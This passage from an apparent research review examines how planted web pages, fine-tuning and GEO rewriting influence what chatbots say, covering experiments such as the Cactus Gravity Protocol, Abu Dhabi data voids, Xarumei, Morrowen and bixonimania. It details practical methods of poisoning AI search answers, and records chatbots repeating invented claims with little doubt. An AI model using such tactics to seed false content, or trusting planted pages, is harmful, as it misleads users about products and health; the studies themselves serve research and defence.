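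Fine-tuning also comes last, so the model doesn't go on to train on trillions more tokens that could make it forget the claim. Slocum and colleagues started with a model that had already been through post-training. Planted pages reach a model before post-training, and in Graf and colleagues' experiment, post-training removed most of the preference. The researchers also chose every document themselves, whereas someone who publishes 40,000 pages can't be sure that enough of them will survive crawling and filtering.

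Fine-tuning may also make a model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned 25 copies of a smaller model, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. They then asked the models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. The fine-tuned models had become worse at telling the two apart, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had not fallen. Implanted beliefs may therefore seem deep partly because fine-tuning makes models worse at recognizing what is real. A few thousand stray pages in pretraining would probably not have such a broad effect.

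### Whether models discount unreliable sources

People usually consider who is making a surprising claim. If a language model's training also took the source of a claim into account, the model might learn little from planted pages, however many there were.

Some experiments suggest that models can learn which sources to trust. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on contradictory descriptions of imaginary chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other training examples named no outlet but agreed with one of them more often. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argue that models may learn to do this without being trained to.

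Slocum and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their own model. They rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to plausible invented ones, or to no one in particular, and the model believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

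These results are compatible. The two invented outlets disagreed, and the training text contained evidence about which was right. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so they could not teach the model that one source was less reliable than another. Ordinary web text contains plenty of disagreement, so a model might learn from it that a particular site is often wrong.

However, the model can use that knowledge only if it can identify where a passage came from. Text extraction keeps the words of a page, which may not include the name of the site. A comment planted under a respectable newspaper's article may even appear to come from the newspaper.

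## How planted pages enter answers through live search

To influence an answer through live search, a planted page only has to reach the model while the chatbot is preparing that answer. It does not have to compete with trillions of training tokens or survive post-training. It can reach the model within an hour of publication, but this takes several steps, and the page can fail at any of them.

### Search, retrieval and citation

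Martinez splits the chance that an answer cites a particular page into three factors:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, if the chatbot searches) × P(cited, if retrieved)

For a planted page to enter an answer, the chatbot has to search the web, the search has to return the page, and the model has to cite it. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so if any one is low, the overall probability is low.

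For *Don't Measure Once* (2026), Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann put 32 questions in German to ChatGPT and three other AI search services in March 2026, up to ten times each. ChatGPT gave no citations in 57.8 per cent of its runs, which they attribute to its not having searched. The first factor, the chance that ChatGPT searches, was therefore about 0.42. Suppose, for illustration, that a search would return a certain planted page 30 per cent of the time, and that ChatGPT would cite the page half the time it appeared. The chance of a citation would be 0.422 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.063, or about 6 per cent. A marketing firm that counted only answers with citations would put it at 15 per cent.

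The first factor depends heavily on the question. Schulte and colleagues' list included the difference between a notebook and a laptop, which a model can explain without searching. In the same month, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, asked ChatGPT about recent news, software versions, competing products and people's experiences, and 98.3 per cent of its answers had citations. With that value, the chance in the example rises to nearly 15 per cent. How often Google's AI Overviews appear also varies with the search. In an audit by Xu and colleagues, described by Martinez, the Overviews appeared for 13.7 per cent of trending searches, but for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions.

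Even when a chatbot does search, it may not find the same pages twice. Schulte and colleagues compared answers using Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two answers share divided by the total number of different sources in both. When they repeated a question within 24 hours, the average ranged from 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject. The figure for consecutive days was similar, at 0.35. Two lists of ten sources that have five in common score 5/15, or 0.33, so a score near 0.35 means that about half of each list reappears. Schulte and colleagues overstate the turnover when they interpret 0.35 as meaning that about 65 per cent of sources change from one day to the next. Still, one query is a poor guide to how often a chatbot cites a page, and they recommend at least seven or eight.

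An answer can cite a page without recommending what the page promotes. *Ask Again* (2026) reports that answers drawing on the same sources, and even on the same search query, can list different items.

### Which sites the services cite

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested whether members of the public can get their own material into AI answers. To find out where the answers came from, they first put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten services: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese chatbots. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, averaging 52 per question, while Alibaba's Qwen averaged 6.5.

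Some services relied on very few sites. The 20 domains that Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin, cited most accounted for 70.8 per cent of its citations. At the other extreme, DeepSeek's top 20 accounted for 20.5 per cent. Several Chinese chatbots also favoured their owners' sites. Sites owned by Baidu received 24.4 per cent of Wenxin's citations, almost 14 times their share in the other services. The services' lists of most-cited domains had little in common, so a page on a site that one chatbot cites constantly may never reach another chatbot's users.

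On average, about eight of the ten domains that each service cited most let strangers publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post harmless test material on 22 publishing sites that the services cited often or widely. They rated the barriers to both steps as low or medium on 15 of the sites. On 18, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit, which received 572 citations, was harder to use because moderators often delete posts and new accounts need to earn points from other users.

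An open site can still be reliable. YouTube carries national broadcasters as well as anonymous accounts, and the researchers classified whole domains, not the individual pages the chatbots cited. But the companies that run these sites make their rules for their own readers, and they cannot control whether a chatbot later presents a post as evidence to someone who has never visited the site.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

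In April 2026 Liu and colleagues began posting articles on nine sites that the services often cited. Each site received one article on each of three subjects, for a total of 27. The subjects were the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented method of preventing bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks; the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years; and an invented split keyboard. Every article contained markers, such as the name of a made-up institute or the claim that the protocol had reduced bubble formation by 94.7 per cent. Before posting, they checked that the markers did not already appear in chatbots' answers or web searches, so that they could trace any later appearance to their articles.

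They then asked all ten services the same questions every day for a week. Eight of the ten cited an article about the invented protocol. Qwen cited articles only on the other two subjects, and DeepSeek cited nothing.

Across all three subjects, 176 of the 1,004 answers (17.5 per cent) cited a planted article, and 7.5 per cent repeated a marker. Of the 176, 129 were about the protocol. The percentages in the table are higher because they leave out services that never cited a planted article on the subject, and count answers from the other services only from the day each first cited one.

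| Subject | Services that cited an article | Answers with a citation | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The gap between the last two columns matters because a citation alone may have little influence on the reader. Perplexity cited the protocol articles in 37.1 per cent of its answers after it first found them, but never repeated a marker. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, repeated one in 65.7 per cent. A repeated marker does not prove that the chatbot accepted the claim, since an answer that quoted the 94.7 per cent figure to question it would also count.

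Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, this time posting only three articles on each. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 per cent cited a planted page and 28.8 per cent contained a marker. DeepSeek again cited none. It was evidently able to search, since its answers to the original 120 questions usually had citations, but the researchers do not explain why it did not cite the planted pages. It may search a different index or be more selective about new posts.

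Nine of the ten subjects produced at least one citation. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the chatbots misread its name and searched for something else.

### Forty posts on a self-hosted site

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of site mattered by writing pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made different claims. They published one on a site that the AI services often cited and the other on a site the services rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site was the first to show up in answers every time.

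The researchers then kept adding articles to the less favoured sites. The chatbots first picked up the material after 20 posts in the best case. A self-hosted WordPress blog did worst, with no citations a week later despite having 40 posts.

Germain's hot-dog article also reached chatbots from a personal website, but it had no competing pages, whereas people had already written about the travel destinations. Germain is a working journalist, so search engines may also have been visiting the site regularly before the experiment. The experiment shows that a page on a private site can get into AI answers, but it is a poor guide to how easily other people could do it. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating 20 or 40 posts as a general rule, since they did not test every subject on every site.

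Publishing more articles on a favoured site seems to bring more citations, though with diminishing returns. The researchers posted between one and 20 articles about each of six invented technologies on Sohu, a large Chinese portal. The technology with one article received 24 citations across the ten services, and the one with 20 articles received 128, or about six per article. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of them. Each technology had a different number of articles, so differences between the technologies may explain some of the increase.

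### A $14 order

The researchers also paid a GEO vendor to do the work. They made up an imaging technique called PedoSAT and posed as scientists seeking more attention for a recent publication. The vendor offered to rewrite their material and aim it at one AI platform for $14.

They paid at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had posted about unrelated commercial subjects. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated several of the invented terms in its answer. None of these terms had appeared in chatbots' answers before the purchase.

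This shows that the whole process, from payment to citation, can cost very little. But it is almost no evidence of how often such an order succeeds, because Liu and colleagues tested one vendor, one subject and one package, and confirmed a citation on one chatbot. PedoSAT had no competitors and no earlier coverage. A company selling headphones would have both, and the same $14 might achieve nothing. A larger test would need many orders from different vendors, including for products that already have rivals, but it would leave more false material online. The researchers deleted the articles they had posted themselves, but could only ask for the vendor's to be removed.

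### What "up to 40%" measured

Most of the posts in these experiments depended on appearing on the right site. GEO firms also sell rewriting, on the theory that a model will use a page more if its text has the right qualities. The best-known evidence for this is *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which reported that rewriting could raise a page's visibility "by up to 40%".

The researchers collected 10,000 questions and the text of the top five Google results for each. For each question they tested, they gave all five texts to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked it for an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again. They tried nine kinds of rewriting, including adding quotations, adding statistics and simplifying the language.

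Their main measure was the share of the answer that cited the page, with more weight for sentences near the beginning:

share = Σ |s| e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

Here |s| is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is the sentence's position in the answer, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. The numerator covers the sentences that cite the page, and the denominator covers the whole answer. In a ten-sentence answer, each word in the first sentence counts for 0.90 and each word in the last counts for 0.37. The researchers then scaled the results so that the five pages' shares added up to 100 per cent.

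The unaltered page had an average share of 19.3 per cent, close to the expected fifth. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2 per cent, an increase of about eight percentage points, or 41 per cent of the original share. This is the source of the "up to 40%" figure. Repeating keywords, an old spamming technique, reduced the share to 17.7 per cent.

The model always received the rewritten page, so the first two factors in Martinez's formula were fixed at one. Martinez points out that the result does not mean that a search is 40 per cent more likely to find the page or that 40 per cent more people will visit it. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Perplexity, where the best rewriting raised the weighted share by about a fifth. But according to Martinez, they uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity did not have to find these pages either.

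Some of the gains may have come from invented evidence. In one rewritten page, a statement about how much chocolate Swiss people eat gained a reference to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". The page's visibility rose by 132.4 per cent.

Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1 per cent on average and the top page lost 30.3 per cent. They present this as good news for small publishers, who often rank lower, but the same change would help a planted page in fifth place just as much.

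### Three useful rewrites out of 54

*C-SEO Bench* tested many of the same kinds of rewriting but measured how much earlier the answer cited the page. It covered product recommendations for general goods, video games and books, as well as questions about news, debates and general web topics. Only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement. Two were for general goods and one was for video games. No method produced a significant improvement with a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

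The best method placed a summary at the top of the page. For general goods, it moved the citation up by an average of 0.36 places. The citation stayed where it was 61 per cent of the time, moved up 26.2 per cent and moved down 12.8 per cent. Leaving the page unaltered but giving it to the model before the other texts moved its citation up by 2.77 places. Adding statistics, one of the more successful methods in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, lowered pages about debates by 0.80 places.

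*C-SEO Bench* also varied the number of pages that used the same method. The average gain shrank as more pages adopted the method and approached zero when all of them did. Early customers of a GEO firm might therefore benefit more than later ones, even if the rewriting works as advertised.

These results conflict less with Aggarwal and colleagues' than they appear to. In the earlier experiment, adding quotations to a page raised its share of the answer's words by 43 per cent before weighting for position and by 41 per cent after. If the model had been citing the page earlier, the weighted gain should have been the larger of the two. The model seems to have written more about the page without citing it earlier, which is consistent with the small change in citation order that *C-SEO Bench* found.

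### Rewrites that make a page harder to find

Neither experiment tested whether a search would still find the page after rewriting. *SAGEO Arena* did, using a collection of 171,003 web pages and 2,700 questions. For each question, a search program picked 100 passages, and a second model re-ranked them by relevance. GPT-5 mini then wrote an answer from the top ten. The researchers chose a page that had reached this last stage, rewrote it without reference to the question, returned it to the collection and repeated the whole process.

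The table shows how often the page passed each stage. The first row is the original page, and the next three are averages over ten kinds of rewriting. The last row shows one of the ten kinds, AutoGEO, which follows rules learned from the preferences of AI search systems.

| What the researchers rewrote | In the search's top 20 | In the top ten after re-ranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
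| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Titles, headings and descriptions | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Main text, using AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |

Rewriting the main text made pages harder to find, mostly because the search program matched words. One rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" with "somnolence", which few people would search for. AutoGEO did worst because it tended to make pages much longer, so words matching the question made up a smaller share of the text.

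Part of the decline comes from the design of the test. Every page was already in the top ten, so re-ranking could only leave it there or push it out. A page that started in thirtieth place might have gained. The fall in retrieval also averaged 2 per cent with search programs that compare meaning, compared with 9 per cent for those that match exact words. But when the researchers counted final citations, none of the ten methods did better than leaving the main text unchanged.

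The same figures suggest that rewriting can still help after retrieval. The model cited half of the original pages in the top ten. After the main text was rewritten, 84 per cent of pages stayed in the top ten and the model cited 47 per cent of the total, or about 56 per cent of those it received (47/84). With AutoGEO, it cited about 67 per cent of those it received (39/58). Some of this rise probably reflects which pages stayed in the top ten, since the ones that dropped out may have been less relevant to begin with. But the figures are what we would expect if rewriting increased the third factor in Martinez's formula and reduced the second.

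A GEO firm could therefore show a client a real improvement in a test and still leave the client worse off. If the firm pastes the old and new versions of a page into a chatbot and compares the answers, it skips the search step, which may not return the new version. Rewriting can avoid this problem. A method that the researchers designed for all the stages together raised the citation rate from 50 to 58 per cent.

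Text written to manipulate a model can have a larger effect. Martinez reports that in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, such text raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent.

### How long citations last

Martinez concludes that a page can change an answer once a search has retrieved it. None of the techniques in the studies Martinez reviewed had a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether searches find a page or on what users do next. Martinez's review ended in July 2026, before Liu and colleagues published results that fill part of this gap. In their study, commercial services had to find the articles on the open web, and nine of the ten services did so for at least one subject. But most of the subjects were invented, and Liu and colleagues followed the articles for only 15 days.

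Doubao cited the protocol on the first of those 15 days, while ChatGPT and Wenxin built up citations more slowly. The researchers deleted all the articles after the eleventh day. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted protocol articles, probably from stored copies, until the experiment ended four days later. Deleting a planted page may therefore take days to have its full effect.

Over longer periods, a page could drop out of answers through normal turnover. Martinez cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues, who compared results for the same searches two months apart. The pages cited in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for its ordinary results. A citation that a GEO firm shows its client in March may be gone by May, although another page making the same claim could have replaced it.

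Evidence that optimisation brings in customers is weaker still. Watanabe and Nakayashiki, whose study Martinez also reviews, examined the visitor logs of a website that had optimised some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the unoptimised pages also rose, to 3.5 times theirs, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82. When they repeated the analysis with a false starting date as a check, the result was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.16).

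## Why invented names are the easiest case

Many of the planted pages that chatbots cited in these experiments described things that do not exist, such as the Cactus Gravity Protocol and PedoSAT. No other page matches a search for an invented name, which gives the planted page an advantage that rewriting it could not. Such a name is an example of a data void, which is a search term or question about which little or no reliable material exists. The idea of a data void predates today's chatbots.

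### Five kinds of data void

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 and developed it with the researcher danah boyd. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from services that generate a page for every town in the country. Anyone could have reached that first page by publishing a few pages containing the name, with a little search-engine optimisation. Being on the first page mattered because people went on to the second in fewer than 3 per cent of Bing searches.

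In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines also showed users no warning when there was too little information, because their designers wanted them to return something for every query.

Golebiewski and boyd describe five kinds of data void in a longer version of the report, published in 2019. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) retells the first two examples below, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) retells the other three.

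- **Breaking news:** people search for a name before reporters have published much about it. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, a group of people used Twitter and Reddit to blame the left-wing Antifa movement before reliable reports appeared.
- **Strategic new terms:** manipulators surround a new phrase with their own pages and then get the media to repeat it. Conspiracy theorists did this with "crisis actors", their name for the survivors and parents they accuse of faking school shootings.
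- **Outdated terms:** writers stop using a term before the public stops searching for it. Activists and institutions once wrote most of the material about "social justice", but newer pages often came from opponents mocking "social justice warriors".
- **Fragmented concepts:** two names for the same thing lead to different pages. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially produced separate sets of results.
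- **Problematic queries:** a loaded question attracts mostly bad answers. A search for "did the Holocaust happen?" used to bring up deniers, because too few reliable pages answered the question in those words.

### A name with one author

An invented product name is the simplest kind of strategic new term. A search for the name finds nothing until its inventor publishes pages about it, and then it finds those pages. Nobody else has much reason to write about a product that no shop sells. The other kinds of void attract competing pages sooner or later. News organisations fill a breaking-news void within days, and old pages still explain what an outdated term used to mean.

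The name also helps the page at later stages of a chatbot's search. A chatbot may reword the question before searching, but it can hardly drop the name of the thing the user asked about. When it reads the results, it finds no source that contradicts the page.

This advantage can last a long time. Anil Dash's post was still Google's first result for "nigritude ultramarine" 15 years after the contest, according to Nieman Lab.

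The weakness of an invented name is that people only ask about it if they have heard it somewhere, so someone has to spread the name as well as publish the page. Guerra and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary supplement called Ulvexa. A seller tells a parents' forum that nothing else helped their child, and a parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe. The parent believes this is independent research, but every page the chatbot can find comes from the seller.

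### Fifty-six voids in Abu Dhabi

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how often planted web pages influence chatbots' answers. They drafted 90 false but harmless claims and kept 56 that met their criteria, one of which was that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about the claim. For each claim, they had ChatGPT write one page of 700 to 1,000 words, including made-up names or findings that would be easy to trace. Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim, once each in neutral, excited and sceptical wording, and collected 504 responses.

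Planted content appeared in 156 of the responses, or 31 per cent. Of these, 144 used the page and linked to it, five repeated its content without a link, and seven only listed the page among their sources.

Where the page was published mattered most. The researchers put 20 pages on a website that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. They put 21 on new sites they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites they left for search engines to discover. None of the 135 responses about those last 15 pages contained planted content, most likely because no search returned the pages. Without these pages, the success rate rises to 42.3 per cent. It was 56 per cent for the old website and 29 per cent for the new sites submitted to Google.

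The old website helped much more with some systems than with others. Gemini, which searches with Google, used or listed the old site's pages in 78 per cent of responses, compared with 14 per cent for pages on the submitted new sites. ChatGPT used or listed the new sites' pages slightly more often, in 43 per cent of responses compared with 38 per cent for the old site. Each page appeared on only one kind of site, so differences between the claims may account for part of these gaps.

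The table shows the results by kind of void. The percentages come from adding up Guerra and colleagues' results for each page.

| Kind of void | One of the planted claims | Responses with planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red | 49% |
| Strategic new term | A "Mandate Skew Index" measures the gap between a party's votes and its power | 33% |
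| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, now offer pregnant women emotional security | 29% |
| Fragmented concept | "Dual-proof login" is a way of signing in (in fact, two-factor authentication) | 27% |
| Problematic query | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 19% |

Invented terms came second, but Guerra and colleagues could not distinguish them from the average after controlling for visibility and other factors. Breaking news had about 3.6 times the average odds of success, and problematic queries had about 0.3 times. The researchers suggest that a recent event makes a page look timely and that a loaded question may make a chatbot more cautious, but they did not test either explanation.

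This result is compatible with invented names being the easiest case, because all 56 pages filled a void of some kind. The experiment therefore compares voids with each other, not with subjects that many people have written about. Most of the new terms were also combinations of ordinary words. A search for "Algorithmic Layoff Tax" would bring up many genuine articles about layoffs and taxes on automation, unlike a search for a nonsense word. Some of the breaking-news claims also contained invented brands. One of the most successful was about MoneyLedger, a fictional start-up that the researchers linked to Singapore's 2026 budget. Planted content appeared in eight of the nine responses for that claim.

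Guerra and colleagues used one page to attach a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails to the Epstein case, a heavily covered subject. The claim appeared in one of nine responses. This is weak evidence about such subjects, because it comes from a single page and the claim was odder than most.

The user's tone made little difference to whether planted content appeared. The rate was 28 per cent for sceptical questions, 31 per cent for neutral ones and 34 per cent for excited ones, and differences this small could be due to chance. Adding phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised the rate from 31 to 39 per cent, so a seller might gain by teaching people to use those phrases in their questions.

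Sceptical questions had a clearer effect on warnings. Of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, only 40 (26.8 per cent) expressed any doubt about it. The share was 41 per cent for sceptical questions and 16 per cent for neutral ones. The parent who asks neutrally for information about Ulvexa would therefore be less likely to receive a warning than one who asks sceptically.

Where the researchers put a page seemed to matter more than how they wrote it. They gave 46 pages features that should attract citations, including statistics, links to sources and an early summary, and removed them from the other ten. The features had no measurable effect, but with only ten plain pages, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

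### Recognition and recommendation

Guerra and colleagues counted successes only when the question already contained the planted term or claim. They did not, for example, ask which supplements are safe for children and check whether the chatbot mentioned Ulvexa. Their 31 per cent is therefore a rate of recognition, or how often a chatbot could give information about something the user had named. Most sellers want recommendation much more, where the chatbot brings up their product without the user naming it.

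In Sharma's test of products from 112 start-ups, described in Martinez's survey, ChatGPT's recognition rate was 99.4 per cent, but its recommendation rate was 3.32 per cent. These were real products, and most presumably had more than one page about them. There is little reason to expect ChatGPT to recommend an invented brand with a single page more often.

Marketing demonstrations can blur this distinction. If a firm asks a chatbot "What is Ulvexa?" and shows its client a fluent answer, the firm has proved only that the chatbot found the client's page.

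### Xarumei and the false investigation

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes the best-known test of whether AI products recognise an invented brand. Makosiewicz, who works for the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, asked eight AI products 56 questions about Xarumei, an imaginary company whose website priced a paperweight at $8,251. While that website was the only source, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the questions acceptably. Gemini often expressed doubt that the brand existed, and Claude always did. Perplexity got about 40 per cent wrong, partly by confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

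Makosiewicz then added a page of official answers denying various rumours, along with three false accounts that contradicted it and each other. One of these, a Medium article written as an investigation, exposed the most obvious inventions in the other accounts and then added its own, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland. Gemini, Google's AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot repeated parts of this version. Gemini and Perplexity gave planted information in 37 to 39 per cent of their answers, while the two versions of ChatGPT did so in less than 7 per cent and cited the official page in 84 per cent.

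Makosiewicz concluded that the most detailed story wins in AI search, even if it is false. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that the test could not compare truth with lies. Xarumei did not exist, so its official page was no truer than the article on Medium. The official page also repeatedly withheld details that the other accounts supplied. And 49 of the 56 questions had false premises, such as a question about the defect rate of the company's glass paperweights.

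Montti is right that the test does not show a preference for lies, and the leading questions probably raised the failure rates. But Gemini first doubted that Xarumei existed and later named its founder. Makosiewicz asked the same 56 questions before and after publishing the false accounts, so the new pages must have caused most of that change.

Xarumei also shows that inventing a name does not give anyone lasting control over it. Makosiewicz wrote all the accounts, but a rival or a former employee could have written the one on Medium. A newly launched real company with an unusual name is similarly vulnerable until other people write about it.

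Similar things happen outside experiments. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, looked into Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a registered company whose website content appears to be entirely fictional. The site claimed that the company had won an award. When ProPublica's reporter searched for the award, Google's AI Overview named the company as a notable recent recipient, apparently based only on the company's own claim.

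### Morrowen and Apollo-9

To test what chatbots recommend, the marketer and writer Deana Burke first asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for buying advice about 8,700 times. According to the marketing company Dataiads, the established brand Native appeared in 81 per cent of the answers about natural deodorant and was the top recommendation from all three.

On 2 July 2026, Burke paid $11.25 for a web address and spent about an hour building a three-page site for Morrowen, a deodorant that does not exist. The site described a product for sensitive skin and compared two common ingredients, magnesium and baking soda. Burke also published one post on Substack, a newsletter platform, but no fake reviews.

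Three weeks later ChatGPT, with web search on, recommended Morrowen first in answer to all four questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, once ahead of a real brand backed by clinical studies. it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* also gives the less publicised results. Morrowen did not appear in answers to 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant is best, or in any answer with web search off. Claude and Gemini never named it. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that other chatbots recommended Morrowen too, but it-daily's account is more specific.

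Burke found that little had been written about the question, as well as about the name. Thousands of pages discuss the best deodorant, but far fewer compare magnesium with baking soda for people whose skin reacts to both. A page written for that question could come up for a user who had never heard of Morrowen.

The samples are small. If ChatGPT recommended Morrowen in one of every ten answers to general questions, there would still be about a 25% chance that the name appeared in none of 13 answers. But 13 answers would have been enough to reveal a rate close to the four out of four on the narrow questions.

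Apollo-9, a fictitious smart wristband, seems to have done better. On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV devoted part of its annual consumer-rights programme to it. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*, a chatbot that CCTV did not name recommended Apollo-9 to people looking for a smart wristband and praised its "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". These phrases came from promotional text that someone had planted online. A day after the broadcast, some users were still getting the recommendation, although most chatbots had begun to explain that the product was not real.

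Smart wristbands are a familiar product, so this looks like a recommendation in a crowded market. But a television exposé shows the attempts that worked, and we can't compare Apollo-9's success with Morrowen's without knowing how many questions failed to bring up the wristband or how they were worded.

### The disease that took both tests

Bixonimania is an imaginary eye condition supposedly caused by computer screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues invented it in early 2024 and described it in two Medium posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review). In the preprints, they thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they wrote that the entire paper was made up.

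In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Chatbots were less likely to bring up bixonimania when a user only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that they first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. Each of the user's answers narrowed the question, until it resembled Burke's question about baking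 soda.

The chatbots' first answers about the disease almost certainly came from search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and Copilot was describing the disease within about six weeks, too soon for it to have learned about the disease in training. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how text passes from Common Crawl into language models, and Scientific American's interview mostly presents it that way, though Osmanovic Thunström also mentions search as a possibility.

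Later answers could have come from either training data or web search. The preprints stayed online for well over a year, and a peer-reviewed article, later retracted, cited one of them as evidence of an emerging condition. Models released in 2025 and 2026 may well have trained on some of this text. Asking those models about bixonimania with search off would help settle the question.

### Why one page can beat forty

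One page was often enough in Abu Dhabi, but Liu and colleagues at Fudan University got no citations from a self-hosted blog with 40 posts. The most obvious difference is that the Fudan posts described real places, so they had to compete with what other people had written about them.

Timing may explain as much. Liu and colleagues reported the blog's failure after a week. In Abu Dhabi, Guerra and colleagues waited ten days for AI companies' crawlers to visit even the pages on the old website, and took their final measurements on day 25. Morrowen took three weeks. The Fudan blog might have earned some citations given more time.

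Extra posts also add little if search engines return nothing from the site. A void makes it easy for a page to rank, but only if the page is in the index. The 15 Abu Dhabi pages that nobody submitted to a search engine failed completely, even though each was the only page about its claim.

### The same hour spent on a real brand

With $11 and an hour of work, Burke changed the answer to a question about Morrowen from "no such brand" to a description that Burke had written. The same effort spent promoting a real deodorant, one of dozens that compete with Native, would probably have changed the answer to a question naming that brand very little, because shops, reviewers and customers had already described it. An old complaint might even have influenced the answer more than the new pages.

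On the narrow question about baking soda, the real brand could do as well as Morrowen, or better if it already had a good reputation. The experiment's most useful lesson for an honest marketer may be that when no page answers a question, any company that sells a suitable product can write one.

The hour of work would probably not help either brand on the general question. Native's position rests on years of reviews, shop listings and articles, and three new pages would have to displace some of these from the few that a chatbot reads. With far more effort, a brand can change the answer to a general question. The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a GEO firm, which posted machine-written articles through thousands of accounts. During those months, the manufacturer came top when users asked several AI assistants to recommend boiler brands.

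Suppose that in one month 100,000 people ask chatbots for the best natural deodorant, 500 ask about irritation from baking soda, and five ask about the invented name Morrowen. If chatbots named Morrowen in half the answers to the last two groups, about 250 people would see it. A real brand that raised its share of answers to the general question by one percentage point would reach 1,000 more people. Invented names are the easiest to plant, but they bring in few customers unless the seller can persuade people to ask about them. A few customers may still be enough for someone selling a fake cure at a high price.

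Researchers still have good reasons to use invented names. They can be sure that any mention came from their own pages, and they avoid damaging a real company. But most published success rates therefore come from conditions that favour the planted page, and they probably overstate what the same work would do for a familiar product. Guerra and colleagues leave the direct comparison to future work. Success already varied widely from one void to the next, so a fair test would have to keep the subject the same while changing how much other people had written about it. It would also mean planting false claims on subjects many people ask about, such as vaccines.

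## Whether propaganda sites are changing what chatbots say

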